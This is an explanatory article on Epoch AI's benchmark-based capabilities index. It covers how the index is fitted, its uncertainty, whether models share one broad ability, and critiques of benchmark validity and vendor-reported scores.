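Nobody sets these values by hand. A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. For a single score *p*, one can solve the equation for *C*:

```
C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α
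  = 145.4 + ln(0.72 / 0.28) / 0.21
  = 149.9
```

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI therefore suggests an index value of about 150. If the same model scored 39% on WeirdML, that score alone would suggest about 140. Epoch AI's method would give the model a value in between and treat the differences from that value as noise, although the model might be better at one kind of task than the other.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 165 therefore doesn't mean that a model is "10% more capable" than GPT-5.

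In September 2026, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164. This small difference in capability could look like a tie on one benchmark in a launch table and a clear win on another. On ARC-AGI, the equation predicts scores of 98.7% for Astra and 98.0% for Fable 5.1, which fits the cluster of recent models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 165, it predicts 55% and 45%.

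The lead may also be too small to be certain. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The estimates are 2.5 points apart, but the intervals overlap. Published values can also change, because Epoch AI refits all the data with each new result.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method assumes that a single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities. They write that this "is of course not the case", but they used a single number because it was the simplest version to test.

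Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability estimate was useful by comparing it with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability estimate explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Combining tests seems to help, though a close match is easier to get because newer models do better on both measures.

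*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds a capability measure from a different set of benchmarks than Epoch AI's index, and the two have a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters little for broad comparisons of models. But both measures consist of benchmark scores, so their agreement doesn't rule out a flaw that most benchmarks share.

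Some of the index's data come from vendors' own reports, so it is not a fully independent check on them. Epoch AI acknowledges that vendors may have picked those scores to look good. It also runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards, which include unfavourable results. Epoch AI can't remove the effect of training aimed at the benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this. The index may therefore understate how far those models trail, which would fit CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's model fell further behind on tests its developer hadn't featured.

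Vendors can also calculate their own indexes. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The resulting values are not comparable with the public ones, even though the method is nearly the same.

### What one number hides

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists separate values for mathematics and software. Astra leads overall but trails Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167. Fable 5.1's software value means it does as well on software tests as expected of a model with an overall value of 167. Astra does better in mathematics, where it set a record of 170.

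A three-point difference on software could be chance on its own, but it fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than their overall values would predict. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall values.

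A single score can also hide a decline in one skill. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Astra scored higher overall and had better analysis, but Sol still had the best presentation of any model. A consultant who upgraded to Astra because of its overall score might get worse slides.

The index can also give a low overall value to a model that does very well in one field and poorly elsewhere, even if that model is the best choice for customers in that field.

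### One broad ability or many

The index works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variation across benchmarks from 2023 onwards. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike.

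The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models rank high on it if they are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranking models were all Claude models.

Other studies find a larger common factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the figure is typically 40–60%. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found about 66%.

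Krakauer also found that the common factor weakened as companies began training models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for models from late 2024 and 2025. This would matter to anyone who uses one score to predict another, but the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Even a large common factor doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability. Later models are generally better than early ones, so scores on different skills would rise together even if each skill had a separate cause. Kearns found that the dominant factor in such studies seems to be largely a proxy for model size. His statistical model, which separates size from ability, predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method.

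Researchers don't agree on the number of abilities either. The *ADELE technical blog* compares three studies that found one, two and three abilities respectively. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models under study and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent all cognitive tasks.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

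The difference matters for work that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a high coding score is a reason to expect good results on an unusual task in, say, logistics, but in the contingent world this holds only if the vendor also trained the model for similar work. Epoch AI sees Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

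### Critics of the scores

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the present system relies too much on the goodwill of AI companies, which can train on public questions and publish only their best results. It compares this with university entrance exams, where nobody would let candidates see the questions in advance and grade themselves.

Wohnig and colleagues also object to how the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of a large pool of questions and their strengths are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions that A fails, A will score about 0% and B about 50%, although they are equally good. Real models tend to struggle with the same questions, so B's advantage would be smaller. The selection method should also have little effect on comparisons between Fable 5.1 and Astra, because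 neither model existed when the organisers chose the questions.

Wohnig and colleagues propose a supervised exam with secret questions, identical test conditions and a signed record of every run. The organisers would regularly replace some of the questions and publish the old ones for inspection. ARC Prize already does part of this by testing models on unpublished tasks itself. Outsiders can't check secret questions while they are in use, so Wohnig and colleagues want a network of reviewers to check them. They have built a prototype, PeerBench, so they are promoting their own system.

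A supervised exam would make cheating and selective reporting harder, but it wouldn't guarantee construct validity. The do-nothing agent would still pass 38% of the airline tasks.

Caban's criticism is about validity. He argues that errors multiply when a test has several stages. If the choice of tasks preserves 70% of the valid information, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, what remains is:

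```
0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42
```

The formula is useful as a warning, but it doesn't give a good estimate. Caban calls it a heuristic, the three percentages are only an illustration, and he could not find a value for the grading stage of any benchmark he examined. Some faults also affect all models about equally. For example, the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the agents' ranking.

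Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and, in 26 of them, found no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. This matters because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field.

The strong common factor is evidence against the most sweeping criticism, that scores are mostly random error. If they were, different benchmarks wouldn't rank models so similarly. It is weaker evidence against the claim that companies train for the tests, since a company that trained for every popular benchmark would raise all its scores together.

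A NIST report uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how the agency's preferred statistical methods can measure uncertainty more precisely. These methods also estimate each question's difficulty, which can help testers understand what a benchmark measures. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme starts with models that interpret images as well as text, so it doesn't yet offer a check on agentic coding scores.
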